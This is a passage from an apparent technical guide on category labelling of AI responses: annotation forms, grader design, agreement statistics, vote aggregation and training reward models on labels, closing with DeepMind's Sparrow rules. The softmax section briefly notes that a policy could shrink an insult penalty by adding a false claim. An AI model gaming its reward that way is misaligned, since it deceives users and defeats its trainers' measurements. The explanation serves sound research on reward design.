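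The real rate of overlap is probably higher than these figures. GPT-4o proposed a single category, so an annotator who agreed with it could move on without looking for a second. Annotators' incentives also depended on how many responses they completed, regardless of how many labels they assigned. Von Recum and colleagues suspect that this created a strong bias towards single labels. Even when multi-select lets annotators record every reason, they may not look for them all, and the layout of the form can also influence their choices.

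The same four people each labelled a smaller set of 501 responses without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions or each other's labels. All four chose the same category for 27% of these responses, and they used four or more categories between them for 10.2%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 between individual annotators and the majority. This is only moderate agreement, although at least three of the four picked the most popular category in more than 70% of cases.

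The number of different labels a response receives reflects both overlap between categories and disagreement between annotators. A response gets two distinct labels if all four annotators tick the same two categories, but also if two tick only "privacy" and the other two only "legal compliance", which is an even split. The 27% therefore understates how often the annotators chose the same set of categories. Von Recum and colleagues attribute many of the cases with four or more labels to vague refusals, and others to refusals that fit two or three categories and also received a stray label. They had also selected the 501 responses for variety, which favours unusual ones, so ordinary data should be easier to label.

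"Information hazards" often appeared with another label because its definition is broad. Requests for racist or sexist text belonged under "NSFW content", but annotators often added "information hazards" when the model had argued that the text could cause psychological harm. The model's explanation for refusing therefore changed how the same kind of request was labelled. A narrower definition could fix that. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that some users might merge the categories for information the model lacks, since annotators often confused "training data limits" with "knowledge cutoff". Merging them loses little if nobody can reliably tell them apart.

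When von Recum and colleagues let language models name several categories for a response, the models usually gave only one, with confidence, and occasionally produced an implausibly long list. The researchers therefore switched the graders to single-choice labelling. Mistral Large then matched the human majority on 52.1% of the responses and GPT-4o on 51.1%, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. Models newer than these 2024 ones may handle several labels better, but a developer should check this before giving a grader a multi-select form designed for people.

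The classifiers that von Recum and colleagues trained return a single category too, although their own definition of a label is a set. The better one turns each response into a list of numbers with an existing language model, computes a score $s_i$ for each category and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(c_i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The category probabilities have to add up to one, so "NSFW content" and "modalities" can't both have a probability above 50%, even if both clearly apply. A separate yes/no probability for each category would have removed this limit. The training data would still have been a problem, because each of the 104,000 synthetic refusals had exactly one label.

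This classifier matched the human majority 52.5% of the time and chose a category that at least one annotator had picked 78.1% of the time. The second measure counts a label as correct if it matches any one of several reasons. Finding one reason may be enough for a rough survey of a dataset, but a developer who wants to find every refusal that involves privacy would miss those the classifier puts under "legal compliance", even if every annotator had ticked both.

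### Judging each category separately

With separate propositions, the annotator or grader answers a yes/no question for each category. The $K$ answers define a subset of $C$, as a multi-select label does, but an honest "no" shows that the annotator considered the category and rejected it, while an empty box on a multi-select form can also mean that they never considered it. Every question needs an answer, so von Recum and colleagues' larger dataset would have required 138,400 answers at 16 questions per response.

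Propositions also let graders express doubt. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that lets a grader answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer then chooses whether to leave that criterion out of the score or count it as zero, partial credit or a failure. This suits unclear responses better than a multi-select form does. An annotator who ticks "privacy" and "legal compliance" for an unexplained refusal may mean that both reasons apply, or that one of them must but it is unclear which, and the form records both judgments the same way.

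The questions can have answers other than yes or no. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has an annotation rubric for responses that automatic graders have already labelled as refusals. Annotators keep that label and record how the response opens, quote the words it uses to decline, and note whether any content comes before those words and what the response fulfils. To label the opening, they read only the first clause, up to about 15 words.

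In the rubric's example, a response offers to help and then declines to write a program that would promote a stereotype. Its opening is labelled "comply", and what it fulfils is labelled "alternative". This response would be hard to place under single-choice labelling because it both complies and refuses. Recording the opening separately from the rest removes the conflict. Separate questions also require fewer definitions than crossed categories. Two questions with three answers each require six definitions, while crossing them would require nine.

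But asking about each category separately doesn't help when one feature of a response fits two definitions. A grader that checks for "judgmental" and "insulting" separately will apply both labels to the remark about selfishness. If the developer then turns each label into a penalty, as some methods do, the policy receives two penalties for the same remark.

### One call or several for a grader

A human annotator sees every category on the form, but a grader can judge each one in a separate call without seeing the others. *Autorubric* does this by default, citing the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the judgment of another. For example, a grader that finds the barking response insulting might then become stricter about its legal claim. Two graders and seven categories require 14 calls per response, although storing the repeated part of the prompt reduces the cost.

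*Multi-Crit* (2025) compared the two methods on a benchmark for graders that read both text and images. The grader compared two responses on several criteria, either in separate calls or in one. GPT-4o did worse on every measure when it judged all criteria in one call, despite instructions to keep each judgment independent. The paper's explanation is that a language model reads its earlier verdicts before writing later ones, so it tends to favour the same response throughout. That would be especially harmful for category labels, which are meant to record when a response is good in one respect and bad in another.

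Newer graders may be less sensitive to this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with cheaper classifiers on 5,003 response-criterion pairs that humans had also judged. The graders judged one criterion at a time in one run and the whole rubric at once in another. Both runs led to the same main conclusions, that the classifiers could often replace the graders and that the two kinds of system tended to make the same mistakes. This suggests that separate calls won't remove errors that the graders share. It doesn't prove that the two methods are equally accurate, particularly since the runs were eight days apart and most of the criteria were quality scales, not fault categories. With separate calls, the number of requests grew with the number of criteria, but the cost rose far less.

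In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how a grader applied per-prompt rubrics, including whether it judged the criteria one at a time or in a batch. They report that these choices substantially affected both the quality of the verdicts and the policies trained on them, but that more accurate verdicts sometimes failed to produce a better policy. A developer choosing between one grading call and several therefore needs to compare the trained policies too, since checking the grader against human labels may lead to the wrong choice.

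## How the labelling form and disagreement shape the labels

Human annotators, like graders, may label differently depending on whether they see the categories together or one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from tweets and from surveys in which people answered questions about themselves. Tweets differ from model responses because they are short, answer no prompt, and can't be refusals or partial answers. The experiments on tweets show that the labelling form can change labels, but the size of the change may be different for model responses.

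### Five layouts for two categories

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each annotator to one of five layouts of the form. The tweets came from a dataset whose original annotators had treated the two categories as mutually exclusive. Kern and colleagues thought this too restrictive and let a tweet have both labels. All five layouts used the same definitions and examples, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

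| Layout | What the annotator saw | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both categories and "neither" on one screen, with the option to tick both | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | For each tweet, a screen on hate speech, then one on offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | For each tweet, a screen on offensive language, then one on hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all of them | 54.4% | 33.5% |
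| E | Offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all of them | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators used each category least when they ticked boxes on a single screen (layout A). They applied about 78 labels per 100 judgments in that layout, compared with 87 to 91 in the others. In layouts D and E, they used each category more when it came first, and the difference for offensive language was 4.6 percentage points.

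The majority labels for whether a tweet was offensive also differed between layouts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between layout A and the other layouts, and 0.70 to 0.74 among the other four. Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with the form, because different people labelled the tweets in each layout and three votes make an unstable majority. But that applies to all five layouts, so it doesn't explain why A's labels agreed less with the rest.

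Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, as a classifier on each layout's labels separately. They tested each classifier on 750 other tweets, with labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it) was 77.2% after training on layout A and 79.2% to 80.2% after training on the others. The layout A classifier also scored lowest of the five on test labels from layout A, so its low score isn't just a result of most test labels coming from other layouts. For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with layout A in the middle. These differences are small, and nobody has shown that they would persist in a reward model trained on a much larger dataset.

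The experiment can't separate several possible causes. Annotators may have ticked one suitable box and moved on. They may also have favoured the box at the top of the list, although that box was for hate speech, which received its lowest share in layout A. Another possibility is distinction bias, the tendency to exaggerate the difference between two things when judging them side by side. An annotator who sees "judgmental" and "insulting" together may ask which fits the word "selfish" better, and tick only that one. In layouts D and E, people went through the same tweets twice and may have been tired or bored the second time. Kern and colleagues regret not including a sixth layout with the boxes of layout A in reverse order, which would have isolated the effect of position.

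*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* reports that annotators' judgments also changed with the order in which they saw the items. Shuffling the items can't remove this effect, but it stops the order from always favouring the same responses.

### Ticking boxes or answering yes or no

Survey researchers have long studied the choice between multi-select lists and separate yes/no questions. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons of the two formats with students at Washington State University. The students marked 4.1 options per question on average when they could tick all that applied, and 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to each option. In the web surveys, they spent about two and a half times as long on the yes/no questions.

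The extra answers may come from more careful thought or from a tendency to say yes. Smyth and colleagues favour careful thought. Students who took longer than average over a tick-all list marked 5.6 options, and the rest marked 3.7. The faster students also tended to tick options near the top of the list. When the researchers added "don't know" or "neutral" to two of the yes/no questions, the new option didn't draw answers away from "yes", as it should have if undecided students had been saying yes out of politeness. The timing evidence is weaker than it looks, because students with more boxes to tick also need more time.

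Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, ran a larger test for the Pew Research Center, asking 4,581 American adults about misfortunes such as losing a job or being overcharged by a mechanic. The yes/no questions produced rates 8 percentage points higher on average. Lau and Kennedy treat the higher rates as more accurate because people are more likely to hide an embarrassing event than to invent one. This argument doesn't apply to labelling, because an annotator has no reason to hide an insult in somebody else's text and may well see one where there is none.

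An earlier Pew experiment is more relevant to labelling tone. In it, 44% of people ticked "honor and duty are my core values" when they chose from a list of traits that described them, but 78% said yes when they had to answer yes or no. Lau and Kennedy can't fully explain the gap, but point to earlier research in which the format affected answers about vague attitudes more than answers about concrete events. The labelling form may therefore heavily affect how often labellers apply a vague category like "judgmental language", and should have less effect on a concrete one like "refusal".

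The size of the effect varies across other tests. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, a review, gives an average difference of 24 percentage points for an experiment that Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues describe in *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”*. In MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*, the difference was 3.1 points when the yes/no questions came one after another and 0.05 points when they formed a grid, so a developer can't correct the tick-all figures just by adding 8 points.

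The misfortunes in Pew's survey ranked in nearly the same order of frequency under both formats, so either form will probably do if a developer only wants to know which fault occurs most often. But if each tick lowers a response's reward, changing the form between two rounds of labelling would change the reward for the same behaviour, because the form affects the number of ticks.

### Repeatable labels from graders

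Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. Their twelve task designs combined three choices:

- whether the model judged both categories in one call, with offensive language first or hate speech first, or judged them in separate calls;
- whether it saw the tweets one at a time or in batches of six;
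- whether it also had to give a confidence score.

Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design. Median agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 between runs of the same model and design, 0.76 between two designs with the same model, and 0.54 between a model and the human majority. Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A developer who tested a grader only by rerunning it could therefore conclude that its labels were dependable, even though a slightly different prompt would have changed many of them.

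Asking about both categories together reduced the share of offensive language labels from people by 6.0 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for the models when offensive language came first. Reiter and colleagues conclude that a test with human annotators can't predict how a model grader will react. The comparison is not quite fair, because a human with both categories on one screen could leave a box empty, whereas a model had to write a verdict on each category even when it judged them together. The models' joint form was closer to two yes/no questions on one page than to a tick-all-that-apply list.

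No correction worked for every model either. Labelling in batches raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. It also cut costs by about 76%, so developers will be tempted to use it. Asking for confidence scores raised the share of offensive language labels by 2.3 percentage points. The confidence scores corresponded more closely to the model's own labels from other runs and designs than to human labels, so discarding low-confidence labels would not solve the problem.

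More data wouldn't solve it either. With 3,000 tweets, an estimate for offensive language has a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way from sampling error alone. When Reiter and colleagues included variation between runs, designs and models, the margin rose to 12.8 points. They recommend labelling the same items under at least two reasonable designs before trusting a grader's figures. They did not train anything on these labels, so we don't know how much of the variation would reach a reward model or a policy.

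### Measuring agreement on one label

Raw agreement between annotators, which developers often use to judge labels, can be misleading when one answer is very common. In *HateDay* (2024), three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets. Their practice on 100 posts and detailed guidelines must have helped, but the tweets were randomly sampled and most were presumably harmless. If three people each marked a random 97% of tweets as harmless without reading them, all three would still agree on about 91%.

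Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two annotators:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which they agree, and $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares that each of them labels $k$. The sum $p_e$ is the agreement they would reach by chance if they kept these shares but ignored the responses.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) provides figures for a worked example of kappa. The benchmark tests whether models harm people with disabilities, for instance by telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Three models answered its 175 prompts, giving 525 responses. Two of the four annotators judged each response harmful or safe, and they agreed on 382 (72.8%). About 26.4% of the individual verdicts were "harmful". Two people who gave verdicts at random at that rate would agree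 61.2% of the time, because $0.264^2 + 0.736^2 \approx 0.612$. Kappa is then $(0.728 - 0.612)/(1 - 0.612)$, or about 0.30, close to the average of 0.31 that Kim and colleagues report.

Among the twelve harm categories, agreement was lowest for pity and glorification, with a kappa of 0.09, and for erasure, meaning responses that ignore a relevant disability, with 0.18. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. The categories describe the prompts, so 0.09 measures how far annotators agreed on whether responses to prompts about pity and glorification were harmful, not whether they could recognise pity. There were only 33 of these responses, and 30 for erasure, so a few changed verdicts would move both values considerably.

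Annotators disagreed most often, on 33% of responses, about denial of human rights and about advice on identity, such as telling someone to hide a disability. Other categories had the lowest kappa. Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree, if nearly all the verdicts in a category are the same, so it helps to check both kappa and the rate of disagreement.

Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement on pity and erasure to real differences of opinion among disabled people rather than to vague guidelines, because the same rubric produced agreement on physical harm. But the rubric could be clear about physical harm and still be vague about pity. To test this, someone would have to rewrite the definition of pity and see whether the annotators still disagreed.

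Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. It compares distances between labels:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j} \delta(a_{ui}, a_{uj}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{s \neq t}\delta(a_s, a_t)$$

In these formulas, $m_u$ is the number of labels for response $u$, $a_{ui}$ is the label from annotator $i$, and $n$ is the total number of labels for responses that at least two people labelled. $D_o$ is the average distance between labels for the same response, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset. For single-choice labels, the distance $\delta$ is 0 if two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if labels for the same response are no closer than labels for different responses.

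### Measuring agreement on sets of labels

Under multi-select labelling, each annotator's answer is a set, and two sets can agree in part. Suppose three annotators label the barking response as follows:

- Ana ticks "partial answer", "judgmental" and "factual error".
- Ben ticks "partial answer" and "judgmental".
- Cleo ticks "partial answer" and "insulting".

No two of these sets are identical. If the developer keeps the distance of 0 or 1, Ana and Ben disagree as completely as two people with no label in common. Jaccard similarity gives credit for the overlap by dividing the number of labels that both annotators chose by the number that at least one of them chose:

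$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Ana and Ben share two labels out of three, so their similarity is 2/3. MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", multiplies the Jaccard similarity by a factor $M$. $M$ is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing.

| Pair | Jaccard similarity | $M$ | MASI similarity |
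|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Ana and Cleo | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

Ana's and Ben's labels are twice as similar as Ben's and Cleo's by Jaccard, and four times as similar by MASI. MASI suits cases where a missing tick may only mean that a labeller looked less carefully. Ben ticked everything that Ana did except the factual error, which he may have missed, whereas Cleo labelled the remark about selfishness differently.

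To use either measure in Krippendorff's alpha, the developer sets $\delta = 1 - J$ or $\delta = 1 - JM$. The average Jaccard distance between the three annotators' sets is 0.58. If two sets drawn at random from the dataset were 0.80 apart on average, and every response produced as much disagreement as this one, alpha would be about 0.27. The choice of distance affects both $D_o$ and $D_e$, so alpha values computed with different distances aren't comparable. The developer also needs a convention for two empty sets, where Jaccard would divide zero by zero. It is sensible to count them as identical, since both annotators found nothing to report.

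Neither measure accounts for what the labels mean. If Cleo had ticked "factual error" instead of "insulting", her Jaccard similarity to Ben would still be 1/3, although "judgmental" and "insulting" refer to the same remark. Merging these two categories and recalculating can show how much of the disagreement comes from their overlap. The average Jaccard similarity rises from 0.42 to 0.78, and the annotators then differ only on "factual error". A developer who saw this pattern across a dataset would do better to clarify the line between the two categories than to retrain the annotators on everything.

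### Turning several answers into one record

The developer usually needs one record per response. A simple rule keeps each category whose share of the votes reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\hat{Y} = \{\,k : v_k / n \geq t\,\}$$

Here $v_k$ is the number of annotators who ticked category $k$, and $n$ is now the number who labelled the response.

| Category | Votes | Share | Kept if $t = 1/3$ | Kept if $t = 1/2$ | Kept if $t = 1$ |
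|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judgmental language | 2 | 2/3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insulting language | 1 | 1/3 | Yes | No | No |
| Factual error | 1 | 1/3 | Yes | No | No |

A threshold of one half gives the same labels as Ben's and drops Ana's label for the false claim about nuisance law, which only she caught. She may have been the only one who knew the law or looked it up. Lowering the threshold to one third keeps her label, but it also lets a single careless tick put a wrong label on a response.

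The right threshold depends on which mistakes annotators tend to make. Suppose each annotator independently notices a real factual error one time in three, and wrongly reports one in 5% of sound responses. With three annotators, a threshold of one half catches 26% of the errors and wrongly labels 0.7% of sound responses. A threshold of one third catches 70% and wrongly labels 14%. With nine annotators, a majority would catch only about 14% of the errors, because each annotator misses most of them. Adding annotators improves a majority vote only when each one is more likely to be right than wrong about the category.

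A developer can therefore set a lower threshold for faults that are easy to miss but possible to verify, and have someone check the flagged responses. A tone category may need a higher threshold, because a single vote for "insulting" can't be checked against a reference work.

Voting on each category separately can also produce records that make no sense. If one annotator calls a response a full answer, another a partial answer and a third a refusal, none gets half the votes, and the record has no response type. Mutually exclusive categories need a joint vote, with a rule for ties. Even when categories can overlap, the final set may be one that no annotator chose. If one annotator ticks "judgmental" and "factual error", another "judgmental" and "partial answer", and a third "partial answer" and "factual error", each category gets two votes and the record contains all three.

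Soft labels avoid the threshold by keeping the shares themselves, here 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so Ana's discovery stays in the data. Kern and colleagues did something similar when they trained on all three annotators' judgments of each tweet without merging them. But "factual error" and "insulting" both get 1/3, even though two people overlooked the false statement, while two read the remark about selfishness and didn't find it insulting. A developer can't tell from the share alone which of these happened.

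Adjudication gives disputed responses to another person. In *DisaBench*, a fifth rater decided the 143 responses on which the two annotators disagreed, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. The published figures are enough to calculate the share of harmful responses under several rules:

| Rule for the 143 disputed responses | Share of responses counted as harmful |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe, so that both annotators must say "harmful" | 12.8% |
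| Leave them out | 17.5% |
| Let a fifth rater decide | 23.6% |
| Count each as half harmful, as soft labels do | 26.4% |
| Count them as harmful, since one annotator said so | 40.0% |

Applied to the same verdicts, the most lenient and the strictest rules give harm rates that differ by a factor of three. Leaving out disputed responses removes those that were more likely to be harmful. The fifth rater found harm in 40% of them, compared with 17.5% of the undisputed ones. The three models ranked the same whether disputed responses were left out or decided by the fifth rater, so the ranking was again more stable than the harm rates.

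Adjudication works best when the adjudicator knows more than the annotators. A lawyer could settle the dispute between Ana and the others. The fifth rater in *DisaBench* had experience testing models for harmful behaviour but had not lived with a disability. According to Kim and colleagues, this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The 23.6% figure partly reflects the rater's view of what counts as harm, and a different adjudicator could have produced a different figure.

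### What the annotators' judgments are for

When annotators disagree, whether a developer should take a vote, keep the share of annotators who chose each label, or ask an expert depends on why the annotators' judgments count. Coyne distinguishes three reasons. Under extension, annotators apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to read. Under evidence, they help establish something independent of the developer, which may be a fact or a community's standards. Under authority, they decide how the model should behave because they represent the public.

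| View | What disagreement means | How to check and combine the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Somebody has misunderstood what the developer wants | Compare them with the developer's own answers; record one verdict, which the developer may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | At least one annotator is wrong | Choose people with relevant knowledge and check agreement; one verdict is usually enough |
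| Evidence about community standards | The community may be divided | Use a representative group and keep the shares; don't expect high agreement |
| Authority | People want different things | Use a random or representative group and a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Different categories on the same form can call for different views of the annotators' role. Ana ticked the box for a factual error, so somebody should check the law, and the two-to-one vote against her carries little weight. Coyne assigns questions of style mainly to extension, because developers have a legitimate interest in how their product's responses sound. On that view, the developer can decide that calling a user selfish is judgmental. "Insulting" depends on community standards, so the quantity to measure is the share of people who take offence. The labels "judgmental" and "insulting" may therefore need different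 rules for combining annotators' answers, even though they overlap on the remark about selfishness.

However, a share from three people is a poor estimate of a community's view. If half the public found "selfish" insulting, exactly one of three randomly chosen annotators would say so 38% of the time. If only a tenth did, it would still happen 24% of the time. Measuring community standards takes many more people per response, so it may only be practical for a sample of difficult cases. The results then go into the rubric as examples.

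Mixing the views can defeat the purpose of each. Coyne gives the example of a developer who wants to learn community standards but dismisses annotators for disagreeing with the developer. *DisaBench* recruited people for their experience of disability but let someone without it make the final decision on disputed responses. Under the authority view, even a representative group is not enough, because the majority can outvote the same minority every time. Whether to give that minority's votes more weight is a moral question, so it can't be answered by measuring agreement.

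Some disagreement arises only because the instructions don't specify whose standard to apply. InstructGPT's researchers said they were training the model on their own preferences, and they favoured contractors who agreed with them. Yet the instructions called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a contractor couldn't tell whether this meant company policy, personal opinion or the standards of the public. Two contractors with the same view of a response could still give different answers because they were applying different standards. For the barking response, the form could use "Does this break our rule against criticising the user?" for the developer's standard or "Would most people in the user's position feel insulted?" for the community's. If the form only has a box marked "insulting", each annotator has to choose which standard to apply.

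## Training a reward model on category labels

Once each response has its final labels, the developer can train a reward model on them by ranking the categories and turning the ranking into preference pairs, by training a classifier to predict the labels, or by training separate models for separate kinds of judgment. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old, but some later reward models still use parts of these methods.

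### Turning categories into preference pairs

Suppose a developer sorts responses to harmless questions into four tiers. Full answers without faults come first, then partial answers without other faults, then refusals and answers with rude or false statements, and finally disallowed content. Six responses to the barking question would land in these tiers:

| Response | Labels | Tier |
|---|---|---|
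| Complete, polite and correct | Full answer | 1 |
| Polite and correct, but leaves out the local authority | Partial answer | 2 |
| The barking response | Partial answer, judgmental, insulting, factual error | 3 |
| Complete and polite, but with a wrong telephone number | Full answer, factual error | 3 |
| Declines to discuss neighbours | Refusal | 3 |
| Suggests poisoning the dog | Partial answer, disallowed content | 4 |

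Six responses make 15 pairs. In 12 of them, the two responses come from different tiers, so the developer can mark the higher-tier response as preferred without anyone having to compare the two, and then use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The other three pairs fall within tier 3 and are left out of training, so the reward model doesn't learn from them that the barking response is worse than a complete answer with a wrong telephone number. The two responses' scores may still differ, because they depend on what the reward model has learned from other pairs, and the policy will favour whichever fault happens to score higher. A developer who wants equal scores can keep the pair, compute the loss once with each response as the winner, and train on the average, which is smallest when the scores are equal.

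With few tiers, both responses in most pairs can get the same label, which leaves the reward model no ranking to learn from. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose the safer of two responses and also labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. In the pairs Meta kept, only the preferred response was safe in 18%, both were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. If Meta had made pairs from the safety labels alone, it would have lost the 82% with matching labels. Meta's safety reward model agreed with the annotators less often on those pairs, at 56.9% when both responses were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe, compared with 94.3% when only one was safe.

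The conversion also discards the reason for a preference. The annotators ticked a box for each fault in the barking response, but the reward model has to infer from thousands of pairs what counts against a response, as it would if it were trained on rankings.

Finally, the comparisons treat a small difference in quality the same as a large one, so the complete answer's win over the partial answer counts as much as its win over the advice to poison the dog. When people compare responses, their disagreement can hint at the size of the difference. A tier rule picks the same winner every time, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, and no particular gap fits best.

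### Adding a margin

A developer can put the size of the gap back by requiring the preferred response to lead by a margin $m$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

With a margin of 3, a lead of three points still produces a loss of 0.69, the same as equal scores without a margin, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The developer could use a margin of 1 for neighbouring tiers and 3 for tiers 1 and 4. However, tier numbers give only an order, so a developer who uses these margins is assuming that the step from a partial answer to an insult is as bad as the step from an insult to poison. To choose better margins, the developer has to decide how bad each category is.

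Meta took its margins from the annotators' grades for each pair. In the version with larger margins, a grade of "significantly better" gave a margin of 3, "better" 2, "slightly better" 1 and "negligibly better" 0. Accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.7% with one, while accuracy on all pairs rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. The margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, and *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale, and most developers still reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser.

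### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Comparisons between reward models trained on ratings and those trained on preferences usually can't isolate the effect of the label type, because the prompts and responses also differ. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this problem by adding preferences to NVIDIA's existing HelpSteer2 ratings. Annotators rated two responses on the five HelpSteer2 attributes, then said which was better and whether the difference was slight, clear or large. Because the same people gave both judgments in one sitting, their ratings may have influenced their preferences.

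The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Pairs made from the ratings would leave out these preferences, just as the four tiers don't distinguish the barking response from the wrong telephone number.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with a known better response. They also tried a "scaled" loss, $-m \log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which weights a pair with a large difference three times as heavily as a pair with a slight one but doesn't require a minimum gap between the two rewards.

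| Training data | Loss or method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Predict the rating | 93.0 |
| Ratings on all five attributes | Predict all five | 92.4 |
| Preferences | Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | Scaled | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs made from ratings | Scaled | 92.9 |

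The last score is the average of the four published category scores, which is how RewardBench calculates its total.

Helpfulness ratings beat plain preferences by 1.5 points, but the gap shrank to 0.3 points with the scaled loss, which accounts for the strength of the preferences. The form of the label therefore made little difference by itself, but the two forms contained different information. Adding preferences to a model already trained on the ratings raised its score by 0.7 points, whereas adding pairs made from ratings changed it by only 0.1. This suggests that a developer with tiered categories would benefit from collecting some real comparisons, particularly within tiers.

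These differences are small, a few tenths of a point, and could come from any of three choices Wang and colleagues made. They selected each model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score, left out 22% of the pairs because the annotators had no clear overall preference, and trained for two passes on the ratings but one on the preferences.

More detailed labels did not raise accuracy. The model with all five attributes scored below the one with helpfulness alone, even though the researchers had tuned its attribute weights on RewardBench itself. Its separate scores do let a developer see, for example, that a response is correct but verbose. Models trained to write the annotators' justifications before naming a winner also did worse, scoring 88.1 compared with 90.0 for models trained only to name the winner. The dataset had just 6,600 tasks and the annotators wrote freely, so fixed categories might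 work better than prose.

### Predicting several categories at once

A classifier keeps the categories separate instead of collapsing them into tiers. For each category $k$, it computes a score $s_k$ and turns it into a probability $p_k = \sigma(s_k)$. Under multi-select labelling, the usual training loss is the multi-label cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[t_k \log p_k + (1-t_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

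Here $t_k$ is 1 if category $k$ applies and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier can give both "insulting" and "factual error" probabilities near 100%. It can also learn from soft labels. If one of three annotators ticked "insulting", the developer can set $t_k$ for that category to 1/3, and the loss is smallest when the classifier predicts 1/3.

With softmax, which von Recum and colleagues used for refusals, the categories compete for a total probability of one. The loss compares the softmax probabilities $P(c_k)$ with targets $q_k$ that must also add up to one:

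$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log P(c_k)$$

To train on the barking response's four labels, the developer would have to pick one or give each a target of 25%.

This competition can distort a reward. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 2 to every category that applies and −2 to the rest. With separate probabilities, "insulting" gets 88% for both the barking response and a full answer whose only fault is an insult. With softmax, it gets 48% for the full answer but 25% for the barking response, because the probability is shared with that response's other faults. If the developer deducted this probability from the reward, the policy could reduce the deduction for an insult by adding a false claim.

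Softmax still suits categories that exclude each other. For the invented taxonomy, a classifier could use softmax for "full answer", "partial answer" and "refusal", and a separate probability for each of the other four categories.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind combined separate yes/no judgments with preferences in Sparrow, a chatbot built on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Sparrow had 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Because the starting model rarely said anything harmful unprompted, the researchers took possible harms from earlier literature instead of waiting for examples.

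The researchers collected violations through adversarial probing, in which a participant saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had. Asking for a particular violation produced examples that people would rarely have found by chance, such as the chatbot giving financial advice. In a separate task, participants chose the best of several responses, and the researchers trained a preference reward model on these choices.

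The rule model took a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken that rule. A single model handled all the rules, but it scored each one separately as "Yes" or "No", so a high probability for one rule didn't lower the probability for another.

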